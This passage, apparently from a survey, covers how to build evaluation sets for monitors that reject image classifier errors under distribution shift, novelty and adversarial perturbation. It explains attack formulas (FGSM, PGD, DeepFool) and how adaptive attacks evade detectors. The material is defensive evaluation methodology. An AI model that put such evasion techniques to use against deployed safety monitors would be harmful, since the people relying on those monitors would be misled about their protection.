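Guérin and colleagues measured a ResNet's accuracy on the CIFAR10 test images at four brightness factors, where 1 leaves the image unchanged. The table converts their figures into counts for a set of 5,000 images. The last column gives a threshold from the earlier rule for rejecting a whole group of images. If a missed error is more than that many times as bad as a wrong rejection, rejecting every image is better than accepting every image.

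| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Errors (should be rejected) | Correct predictions (should be accepted) | Break-even cost of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.937 | 315 | 4,685 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 980 | 4,020 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 2,240 | 2,760 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 3,105 | 1,895 | 0.6 |

Unlike a novelty set, a shifted set includes both correct and incorrect predictions, so it also tests whether the monitor rejects too many correct ones. At a brightness factor of 2, a monitor that rejects every brightened image catches all 980 errors but also discards 4,020 correct predictions. Even at a factor of 4, more than a third of the predictions are correct.

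The false rejection rate on shifted images needs its own line in the results. A monitor that rejects 5% of the 4,650 correct predictions on ordinary images and 60% of the 4,020 on shifted images at a factor of 2 has a combined rate of about 31%, which is far from the rate for either group.

To choose severities, test builders can start with the conditions the system will meet. If they have recordings from the actual camera, they can measure how much brightness and sharpness vary, cover that range, and add a level beyond it. They can also use the accuracy of $f$ as a guide. A level at which accuracy barely falls mainly tests whether the monitor accepts harmless changes, while a level at which $f$ is usually wrong mainly tests whether it detects damage. Levels in between produce enough correct and incorrect predictions to measure the monitor well on both. With 980 errors, for example, a recall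 of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

The scales of different transformations aren't comparable, since nobody can say whether a blur radius of 2 is more severe than a brightness factor of 2. To compare a monitor's results on blur and brightness, test builders can pick levels at which $f$ has the same accuracy, say 80%. They should choose all the levels before running the monitor, or they may end up keeping the ones on which it does well.

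### When does an image lose its class?

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. If each value is multiplied by a brightness factor of 4 and capped at 255, every value above 63 becomes 255, and a pale dog on snow becomes a white rectangle. Such an image no longer has a true class, so test builders need a way to decide which images have lost theirs.

One way to check whether altered images are still readable is to show them, without the originals, to several people and ask them to choose a class from the list. If most of them choose the right class, the image keeps its label. Otherwise, it moves to a group of unreadable images, where every prediction counts as an error. Reviewers should also see some unaltered images, because CIFAR10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide and people will misread a few even when they are unaltered.

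Leaving unreadable images in the set makes good monitors score worse. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 images at a factor of 4 are unreadable and $f$ is right on 250 of them. A monitor that rejects all 1,000 and makes no other mistake then has a false rejection rate of 250/1,895, or 13%. Some of those 250 correct predictions would be luck. The network that Guérin and colleagues tested misread several brightened images as planes, and a classifier that answers "plane" for every washed-out CIFAR10 image is right one time in ten.

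However, a network may still recognise an image that people cannot. If $f$ correctly classifies 60% of the unreadable images in a ten-class task, the images evidently still contain usable information, and it would be wrong to count every prediction on them as an error. Test builders should check $f$'s accuracy on these images before moving them, and report them separately if the accuracy is well above chance.

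Some transformations change an image's correct class but leave the image clear. Mirroring a "turn left" sign makes it a "turn right" sign, and rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9. A transformation is therefore unsuitable for any class whose meaning depends on the property it changes.

### Keeping copies together

All versions of one photograph, like views of the same runway, belong on the same side of the split between tuning and evaluation data, because a cat that is hard for $f$ to recognise in the original is probably also hard to recognise when blurred.

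Dang and colleagues randomly split the in-distribution set and the target threat set into halves, one for tuning and one for evaluation. If both sets come from the same 10,000 photographs and someone splits them independently, about 2,500 of the 5,000 altered images in the evaluation half will have their originals in the tuning half. Test builders can avoid this by numbering the original photographs and splitting the numbers before applying the transformations.

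The leak is probably small when engineers tune only a threshold, because a single number cannot store much about individual images. It could be larger if they also use the tuning data to train the monitor or to choose among many versions of it. No study appears to have measured the leak.

Copies also provide less evidence than the same number of independent images. Applying all 75 corruptions from ImageNet-C to 5,000 photographs gives 375,000 images. If results on versions of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.3, then by the formula for grouped images, the 375,000 images are equivalent to about 16,000 independent ones. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling the original photographs, each with all its copies.

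### Why one severity is thin evidence

Guérin and colleagues and Dang and colleagues each tested one level per transformation. This was enough to compare many monitors across many threats, but it doesn't show how a monitor's performance changes with the level. Dario and colleagues' OOD monitor, which rejected nearly every runway image with mild noise, would have looked excellent at a noise level that made nearly every prediction wrong.

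A single level also covers only one direction of change. Brightness factors above 1, for example, imitate overexposure but not dusk. Different kinds of shift affect monitors differently. *TASTE* (2026) tested detectors on corruptions, geometric changes and other shifts, and found that performance varied substantially between corruption types. It describes translations, which move the whole picture sideways or up and down, as largely harmless to the type of network it used.

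An average over many corruptions hides these differences, so the results should list recall and the false rejection rate for each transformation at each level. Five transformations at three levels need only fifteen rows, and a monitor that fails at one level but not at the next is easy to spot.

### Accepting shifted images while rejecting new classes

Some researchers test whether monitors reject images of new classes and accept images of known classes, however unusual they look. Yang and colleagues introduced this task in 2022 as full-spectrum detection. Earlier tests either left out shifted images or counted them as out-of-distribution (OOD), so a monitor could succeed just by detecting differences in style.

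They demonstrated the problem with a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST. A score based only on statistics from the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style, separated the digits from images of letters with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.888 for MSP. When they added house numbers and another collection of digits as images the monitor should accept, MSP's AUROC on the letters fell to 0.325, far worse than chance. But a small network trained on MNIST probably misreads many house numbers, and it would be reasonable for a monitor to reject those predictions.

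Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, built a much larger version for ImageNet. They started with 45,000 ordinary test images and added three groups of shifted images that monitors should also accept:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from its 75 combinations of corruption and severity
- all of ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in other styles, such as drawings
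- all of ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs of the original 1,000 classes.

The novelty sets were the same as in the standard benchmark, so any change in the results comes from the added images. One of the two near-novelty sets, SSB-hard, contains many images of known classes, which affect both versions of the benchmark.

The AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10% on near novelty. MSP dropped from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, which first sorts classes into broader groups, fell the least, from 0.729 to 0.662. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to flag shifted images of known classes as OOD. They object to this because a person would still call a blurry dog a dog, and rejecting such images wastes the classifier's ability to handle them.

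Both objections assume that $f$ recognises the dog. The accuracy listed for the classifier also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%. If that figure covers all the images monitors had to accept, $f$ was wrong on almost half of them. Even a perfect error detector would then do worse on the full-spectrum benchmark. Suppose it gives every wrong prediction a score of 1 and every correct one a score of 0. All novel images get a 1. A share $a$ of the known-class images, those that $f$ classifies correctly, get a 0, and the rest tie with the novel ones, so

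$$\text{AUROC} = a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

This gives 0.88 for the standard benchmark and 0.77 for the full-spectrum one. A detector that perfectly separated wrong predictions from correct ones would therefore lose 11 points. MSP lost 15, so part of its loss may come from rejecting predictions that were wrong. Measuring that part would require error labels on the shifted images.

Training $f$ with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training image, helped with both problems. It raised the AUROC of a detector called SHE from 0.612 to 0.697, the best near-novelty result in the full-spectrum test. It also raised the classifier's listed accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5%.

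More recent results are also poor. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), five common scores had average AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.71 on corrupted images. At thresholds that accepted 95% of the known-class images, they also accepted 79% to 85% of the novel ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that scores based on a classifier's output depend too much on how an image looks, which would make a blurred cat hard to tell from an unknown animal.

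### Should every shift raise an alarm?

Other researchers want monitors to flag the shifted images that full-spectrum tests require them to accept. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that shifted inputs can make a network's output unreliable, so a detector should catch them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as data to detect. *COOkeD* (2025) instead treats shifted images of known classes as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images, labels shifted images as OOD in one task and as in-distribution in another. A high detection score on shifted data can therefore be good or bad, depending on the paper's labels.

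A detector can respond strongly to a shift that does little harm, so an alarm on every shift would not make sense. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studied models for tabular data and examined four shifts in detail, in data on hospital readmissions, bank marketing, credit defaults and the US census. None of the four lowered accuracy by more than 4.84 percentage points, the paper's threshold for a harmful shift. Yet five common detectors all separated the old data from the new with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

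Flagging every shift makes sense when a person can take over with little disruption, or when the rules forbid using the system outside tested conditions. When a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, radiologists can read all its images until engineers have measured the accuracy of $f$ on them. A change across a whole batch is enough to start this review, so the alarm need not judge images individually. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector for deliberate attacks that judges images in batches. To check for false alarms, the paper uses CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the CIFAR10 classes, as a harmless shift, and fewer than 10% of those batches raised an alarm. That figure does not predict how often a monitor would reject individual images.

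Tolerance suits systems that must keep working in changing conditions and lose a lot with each rejection. A car, for example, cannot brake for every wet frame in a drizzle. But if $f$ misreads a speed limit in that drizzle, the monitor should reject the prediction, and a full-spectrum test would count that rejection as a mistake. Drizzle images with error labels are a better test for the car because they penalise both needless braking and failure to reject a misreading.

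## How is a set of adversarially perturbed inputs built?

An adversarial perturbation exploits the weaknesses of one particular classifier, so test builders have to make a separate set of attacked photographs for each classifier $f$. They can reuse foggy or overexposed photographs, because those changes don't depend on $f$.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that an image that fools one network often fools another, even one trained in a different way on different data. But some attacks fail on the second network, so a set built against an old classifier understates what an attacker could do to a new one. Test builders therefore need to rerun the attacks whenever $f$ changes, even if the only change is retraining.

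### How large may the change be?

Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. The limit is the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest distance allowed between the original $x$ and the altered image $x'$:

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The letter $p$ stands for the way of measuring distance. Researchers mostly use two:

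$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|, \qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $L_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all pixel values. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a common $L_\infty$ limit is 8/255, so each value can change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

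Budgets in the two measures are hard to compare because $L_2$ depends on the size of the image. A CIFAR10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $L_2$ budget of 3.0. On CIFAR10, the $L_2$ budget allows every perturbation that the $L_\infty$ budget allows, and many more. This is no longer true for images of 96 × 96 pixels, where changing every value by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 5.2, which is over the $L_2$ budget.

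A budget can also be so large that the image loses its class. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) included $L_\infty$ budgets of up to 0.5, which let an attacker turn any image into a plain grey square. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, criticises a test on handwritten digits whose $L_2$ budget of 8.9 exceeded the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Test builders can use the readability check for shifted images here too.

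### Three standard attacks

Guérin et al. and Dang et al. built their adversarial sets with the same three attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool. All three need access to the weights of $f$.

FGSM starts from the loss $L(x, y)$, a number that is large when $f$ gives the true class $y$ a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases it:

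$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Any value that would leave the range from 0 to 1 stops at the edge.

As an example, an invented classifier takes two pixel values, computes $g(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2 + 0.2$, and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For a cat image with values (0.5, 0.3), the result is 0.5. With a budget of 0.05, FGSM changes the values to (0.45, 0.35) and the result falls to 0.15. The classifier still answers "cat", so the attack fails. With a budget of 0.1, the values become (0.4, 0.4), the result is −0.2, and the answer is "dog".

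In a real network, the gradient changes from point to point, so one large step may go in a poor direction. PGD takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient each time. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the general form, which for an $L_\infty$ budget is

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

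Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj clips any pixel value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit. PGD starts at a random point within the budget.

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, so it needs no budget. It treats the classifier as if its boundaries between classes were straight, moves to the nearest boundary, and repeats this until the answer changes. The boundary in the invented example really is straight. Its distance from the cat is

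$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}} = 0.1,$$

where $w$ holds the weights 3 and −4. DeepFool would move to (0.44, 0.38), where the result is exactly 0, and then slightly further.

DeepFool stops just past a decision boundary, where the two most likely classes are almost tied, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can barely exceed 0.5. A monitor that rejects any prediction with an MSP below 0.6 would catch nearly all of these errors. PGD, by contrast, often keeps increasing the loss after the predicted class has changed, which can produce confident errors that the same monitor accepts.

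Guérin et al. and Dang et al. ran the attacks with a software library's default settings. Defaults can change between versions, so a test report should state the budget, the step size and the number of steps.

### What to record for each image

Test builders need the prediction of $f$ before and after the attack and the size of the change, preferably in both measures. They should compute the second prediction and the size from the saved image file, because ordinary image formats round every value to one of 256 levels. An $L_2$ change of 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR10 image moves each value by 0.0018, less than half a level, so rounding would remove it.

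$f$'s predictions on an original image and its perturbed version can each be right or wrong, which gives four possible cases. In the invented adversarial set, $f$ is right on 500 of the 5,000 images and wrong on 4,500. Suppose that test builders made this set from 5,000 ordinary photographs, that $f$ classified 4,650 of those photographs correctly, and that the attack corrected none of the 350 errors.

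| Prediction before | Prediction after | Images | Error-detection label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong (attack succeeded) | 4,150 | Reject |
| Right | Right (attack failed) | 500 | Accept |
| Wrong | Wrong | 350 | Reject |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | Accept |

The attack succeeded on 4,150 of 4,650 images, or 89%. The 350 images that $f$ misclassified before the attack don't count as successes. An attack that stops as soon as $f$ is wrong would leave those images unchanged, so they could appear in the evaluation set twice, once as ordinary images and once as attacked ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoid this by attacking only images that $f$ first classified correctly.

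Researchers disagree about whether to keep failed attacks, but Granese and colleagues, *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023), and Vashagh and Razavi-Far all discard them. In the error-detection setting, a failed attack leaves a correct prediction, which the monitor should accept. Suppose a monitor rejects 90% of all attacked images, whether $f$ is right or wrong. If test builders discard the failed attacks, the monitor has 90% recall and no false rejections on the attacked images. If they keep 500 failed attacks, the monitor also rejects 450 of those correct predictions, which shows that it responds to the perturbation and not to the error.

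It is best to keep failed attacks in their own group, so that readers can see the results with and without them. Rejecting them is reasonable, because someone is tampering with the input and the next attempt may succeed. But a separate alarm can alert the operator to the tampering without losing a correct prediction, and in a car, rejecting every failed attack would let an attacker force the brakes on without fooling $f$.

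### Attackers who know about the monitor

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool perturb images to fool $f$, without using the monitor. A fixed set of such images therefore represents an attacker who doesn't know that the monitor exists. An adaptive attack searches for an image that $f$ gets wrong and the monitor accepts.

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against attackers who knew nothing about the detector. All ten failed against attackers who knew exactly how the detector worked. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

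One of these detectors caught 98.5% of the attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger. The detector would have looked almost perfect on a fixed test set of attacks made without knowledge of it.

The most resistant of the ten detectors looked for disagreement between randomised versions of the network. On CIFAR10, it caught 95% of attacks designed without knowledge of the detector. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed with that knowledge was weak, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. A better attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR10 it needed changes about five times larger than without the detector, but they were still invisible to the eye. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attack, they would have greatly overestimated the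 detector.

Keeping the detector secret offered little protection. In a test on handwritten digits, 90% of the attacks succeeded against this detector even though the attacker had no access to the network it protected.

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defence papers that test against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all in 2020. They then selected thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed their inventors' own adaptive tests, and got around every one. At least three of the thirteen are detectors, while some of the others try to classify attacked images correctly instead of rejecting them. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each has to fit the defence. No library can therefore supply a ready-made adaptive test set.

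*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews a decade of defences that later attacks broke and finds that none of them combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness. Recent detector papers, such as *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), include attacks designed to evade the detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results give an idea of what a detector trained for this situation can do. Their monitor is a second network that begins as a copy of $f$ and learns from attacks aimed at both. It rejects a prediction when the second network gives the class chosen by $f$ too little probability. They set the thresholds to reject about 5% of ordinary images and then attacked $f$ and the monitor together. These are the shares of successful attacks on $f$ that also got past the monitor:

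| Dataset | Three attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 | One attack with an $L_2$ budget of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 57% to 58% | 96% |
| SVHN | 56% to 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% |

The training used only $L_\infty$ attacks, so the poor $L_2$ results on CIFAR10 and SVHN may only show that the monitor had not learned to handle $L_2$ changes. But this does not explain why $L_2$ attacks did worse than the others on STL-10. The budgets are a likely explanation, because SVHN images are the same size as those in CIFAR10, where 3.0 is the looser limit, while STL-10 images normally have 96 × 96 pixels.

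More than half of the attacks evaded the monitor in every case except the $L_2$ attack on STL-10. Still, the monitor did substantially better than older detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked directly with $L_\infty$ budgets, including one based on MSP.

### Scoring several attacks by the worst

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so an average over several attacks can be misleading. Granese and colleagues attack each image in several ways and count it as caught only if the detector catches every version that fools $f$. Let $x_i^a$ be image $i$ after attack $a$, and let $E_i$ be the set of attacks that make $f$ wrong on it. The worst-case recall is then

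$$\frac{\#\{i : E_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and the monitor rejects } x_i^a \text{ for every } a \in E_i\}}{\#\{i : E_i \neq \emptyset\}}.$$

Suppose three attacks all succeed on the same images, and a monitor catches 90%, 85% and 80% of the altered versions. Its average recall is 85%. Its worst-case recall, the share of images for which it catches all three versions, is 80% if the misses overlap as much as possible. If it never misses the same image twice, the misses of 10%, 15% and 20% add up, and worst-case recall falls to 55%. Test builders can't calculate worst-case recall from the three separate recalls, so they need to record which versions come from the same image.

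Granese and colleagues tested five detectors this way. On CIFAR10, the best had an average AUROC of 0.72 and the worst 0.53, barely above chance. To catch 95% of the attacked images, even the best would have had to reject 66% of the natural ones.

Detection performance depended heavily on the choice of attack. The feature squeezing detector compares the network's predictions before and after simplifying the image. With budgets in $L_1$, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the detector's AUROC was about 0.93 against three versions of PGD, but 0.735 against a fourth, which pushes images towards the region where $f$ is most uncertain. A team that tested only one of the first three would have missed this weakness.

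Oddly, the combined AUROC of 0.754 was slightly better than the score for the fourth version alone. Granese and colleagues attribute such cases to discarding failed attacks. If one attack fails on an image and the detector catches all the others, the image counts as a success for the detector in the combined score but is left out of the score for the failed attack. Comparing the scores on the same set of images would avoid this.

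Adding an attack that fools $f$ on the same images can only lower a worst-case score or leave it unchanged, so scores from papers with different numbers of attacks are not comparable. Adding very similar attacks may reveal little. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's three $L_\infty$ attacks gave almost identical results on each dataset, and only the $L_2$ attack revealed the much larger weakness on CIFAR10 and SVHN.

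Worst-case recall, like any recall figure, needs to be reported with the false rejection rate on ordinary images. The attackers in this scheme still don't know about the monitor, as Granese and colleagues acknowledge. The scheme finds the worst attack on a list, but an attacker who knows about the monitor may find a worse one.

### Why reliable detection is so difficult

Tramèr proved that rejecting an attacked image is closely related to classifying it correctly, although many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier. If a monitor protects $f$ against every change up to a distance $\varepsilon$, one can use the monitor and $f$ to build a classifier that resists every change up to $\varepsilon/2$.

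Suppose that $f$ classifies an image $x$ correctly and the monitor accepts the prediction. Suppose also that for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either $f$ is right or the monitor rejects. An attacker now moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. The new classifier works as follows:

1. If the monitor accepts the prediction on $\hat{x}$, the classifier gives that answer, which must be right.
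2. If the monitor rejects it, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the monitor accepts. There is always at least one, because $x$ itself lies within that distance.
3. It gives the answer of $f$ for the image it has found. That image is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, so this answer must also be right.

The search in the second step would take far too long in practice, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier with great robustness would be surprising, because nobody knows how to gain robustness from extra computing time and a shortage of training data seems to be the greater obstacle. His argument is persuasive but depends on what researchers knew how to do in 2021.

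The theorem gives test builders a way to check whether a result is plausible. For a monitor with false rejection rate $\varphi$ and miss rate $1-r$, and a classifier with error rate $e$ on ordinary images, the share of images that the pair handles safely is at least

$$1 - \big(\varphi + (1 - r) + e\big).$$

Suppose a team tests a CIFAR10 monitor with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and reports that it misses 2% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary predictions. If $f$ has an error rate of 7%, subtracting all three rates from 100% leaves 86%. The team's results would then imply a classifier with 86% accuracy under attack at 4/255, when the best that Tramèr knew of had 79%. Either the team has made a breakthrough or its attacks were too weak. The same calculation gives only about 30% for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results on CIFAR10, which raises no such suspicion.

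Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. He names the lack of adaptive attacks as a main reason. For one detector, the claim was 75% at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9, while the best known classifier reached 30% at half that distance.

A detector can pass the check and still be defeated. Another detector on his list implied only 66%, below the best classifier's 79%, yet Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated it in 2020. The check also does not cover attacks that replace a patch of the image, because the size of a patch is not a distance of the kind the proof requires.

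### Which claims does a fixed set support?

For the images on which a fixed attack fools $f$, the measured recall is an upper limit on the monitor's recall against an informed attacker with the same budget. That attacker can use the same altered images or look for better ones, so the monitor will probably do worse. A bad result on a fixed set is therefore conclusive, and if a monitor misses half of the PGD errors, engineers do not need to design an adaptive attack.

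A good result supports a narrower claim, such as "The monitor rejected 80% of the errors that PGD caused in this version of $f$ within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, while rejecting 5% of correct predictions on ordinary images. The attack was not designed to evade the monitor." A fixed set is also useful for comparing two versions of a monitor for the same $f$, but the better score is not evidence of security. Carlini and Wagner advise against testing only on handwritten digits or only with FGSM, since most detectors that catch FGSM fail against stronger attacks.

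Even this narrower claim applies to few real situations. Dirt or a faulty sensor is very unlikely to produce the precise pattern that PGD computes, so the result is little evidence of how the monitor handles accidents. The claim also assumes an attacker who knows the weights of $f$ but does not know the monitor exists. That could happen if engineers build $f$ from a public network and add their own monitor, although attackers may eventually learn about it.

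If an attack is a serious possibility, someone has to try to defeat the complete system, preferably people who did not build the monitor and have time for more than one attempt. Even if they fail, that does not prove the system is safe. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) distinguish attacks from verification, which proves mathematically that no change within a budget can alter the answer. At that time, verification worked only for small networks or with approximations. Guarantees were still modest in 2021. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the best detector with a proof handled 37% of images safely.

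## Why is each threat assessed on its own?

Dang and colleagues tested monitors on nine threats but never mixed two of them in one evaluation set. They argue that separate sets expose distinct failures and that several threats are unlikely to occur at once. The first reason is convincing, but the second is weaker because some threats do occur together.

### What happens when the sets are pooled

In the running example, suppose a monitor catches 210 of the 350 errors on ordinary images, 4,500 of the 5,000 on novel images, 1,125 of the 2,250 on shifted images and 450 of the 4,500 on adversarial images.

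| Source of the errors | Errors | Caught | Recall on these errors | Recall with in-distribution errors included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 350 | 210 | 60% | – |
| Novelty | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% | 88% |
| Shift | 2,250 | 1,125 | 50% | 51% |
| Adversarial | 4,500 | 450 | 10% | 14% |
| All pooled | 12,100 | 6,285 | – | 52% |

The pooled figure of 52% gives no hint that the monitor catches most novel images and hardly any attacks. It is an average of the recalls $r_k$ in the third column of numbers, weighted by the number of errors $E_k$ from each source:

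$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_k E_k\, r_k}{\sum_k E_k}.$$

With the same monitor and threshold, pooled recall rises to 5,880/8,050, or 73%, if the test builders cut the adversarial set to a tenth of its size. It falls to 29% if they cut the novelty set to a tenth instead.

Test set sizes usually depend on how much data happens to be available. SVHN has 26,032 test images and LSUN's usual test set has 10,000, so in a pooled novelty set, house numbers would count 2.6 times as much as scenes. Attacked images take only computing time to make, so a team can make as many as it likes.

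Pooling can also change which monitor scores higher. Suppose a second monitor catches the same errors as the first on ordinary and shifted images, but catches 60% of the novel images and 50% of the attacks. With the full sets, its pooled recall is 54%, compared with 52% for the first monitor. With the small adversarial set, its pooled recall is 57%, and the first monitor's is 73%.

Separate evaluation sets still have a little of this problem, because each one includes the errors on ordinary images. If the adversarial set had only a tenth as many attacked images, recall on it would be 255/800, or 32%, instead of 14%. Test builders should therefore also report recall on each threat's own errors. Since a deployed monitor has one threshold, all these results should use the same threshold rather than the best one for each threat.

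Separate results also help engineers decide what to do next. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that risks and suitable responses differ between families of shift, even within one type. If recall is poor on blurred images, engineers might fit a better lens or add blurred training images, but neither would help with an unknown animal.

### Fault injection with traffic signs and small photographs

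The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues borrows its design from fault injection, in which engineers put faults into a system to see whether its protections respond. The team adapted an older method called FARM, short for faults, activations, readouts and measures. The activations were ordinary images, and the faults were threat images. The readouts, taken for each image in a random stream, were the true class, the classifier's prediction, the monitor's decision and the outcome for the whole system. The measures were separate scores for how well the monitor recognised threat images and how it affected the system.

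The framework allows one dataset to contain all threats, but the team made separate datasets for each threat category. Three of the 79 datasets contained new classes. For the others, the team altered CIFAR10 photographs and images of German traffic signs with FGSM and 19 transformations at different intensities.

The three monitors check different parts of the classifier. ALOOC tries to rebuild the input image and rejects the image if the result is too different. Outside-the-Box checks the hidden layers, and ODIN checks a rescaled version of the softmax output. Their inventors had tested them only on new classes. Ferreira and colleagues tuned them using only ordinary images, which is harder but more realistic than ODIN's original procedure of calibrating it on OOD images.

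The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

It is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that does no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. The paper prints detection results for 11 of the datasets, all scored with OOD labels:

| Ordinary images | Threat | ALOOC | Outside-the-Box | ODIN |
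|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Novelty: Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German signs | Novelty: CIFAR10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR10 | Novelty: German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs | FGSM attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR10 | FGSM attack | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| German signs | Rotation | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| German signs | Heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
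| German signs | Heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR10 | Rotation | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| CIFAR10 | Heavy snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR10 | Heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Most values are close to zero, but ALOOC's results on traffic signs range from 0.81 in heavy snow to −0.28 in heavy fog. Its average over the six shifted sets is 0.17, which would suggest that it is weak on all of them, while a test in heavy snow alone would suggest that it is excellent.

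Every monitor made the system worse on ordinary images. The least harmful was Outside-the-Box on the traffic sign dataset and ODIN on CIFAR10.

The false alarm and miss rates may be swapped in the printed tables. A monitor with fixed settings should have the same false alarm rate each time it is tested on the same ordinary images, while its miss rate varies with the threat. In the tables, however, ODIN's miss rate is 0.81 on all four altered versions of CIFAR10, while its false alarm rate ranges from 0.08 to 0.32. If they are swapped, Outside-the-Box accepted every image in the CIFAR10 snow test, rather than rejecting every image as the printed rates suggest. A swap would not affect the MCC values, because exchanging the two classes leaves the formula unchanged.

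### Do larger comparisons find the same thing?

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared a wider range of monitors on six datasets, with error labels. The threats included corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and near and far novelty. Each monitor's score was the error rate among the predictions it accepted, averaged over all possible thresholds, so a lower score is better.

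These are their results for two monitors of a CIFAR100 classifier. One uses the maximum softmax probability, and the other uses the maximum logit, the largest output before softmax. Both average their scores over 50 runs of the network, each with random parts switched off.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Unfamiliar subtypes | 21.7% | 22.0% |
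| Corrupted | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Near novelty (CIFAR10) | 31.1% | 31.5% |
| Far novelty (house numbers) | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Far novelty (Tiny-ImageNet) | 31.8% | 29.8% |

The maximum logit does better on far novelty and worse everywhere else. The last row is less reliable than the others because a quarter of the Tiny-ImageNet images show CIFAR100 classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the usual OOD detectors perform best on far novelty, no longer do so on near novelty, and do worse than softmax scores on most covariate shifts. No method from the literature beat the softmax scores across the whole range.

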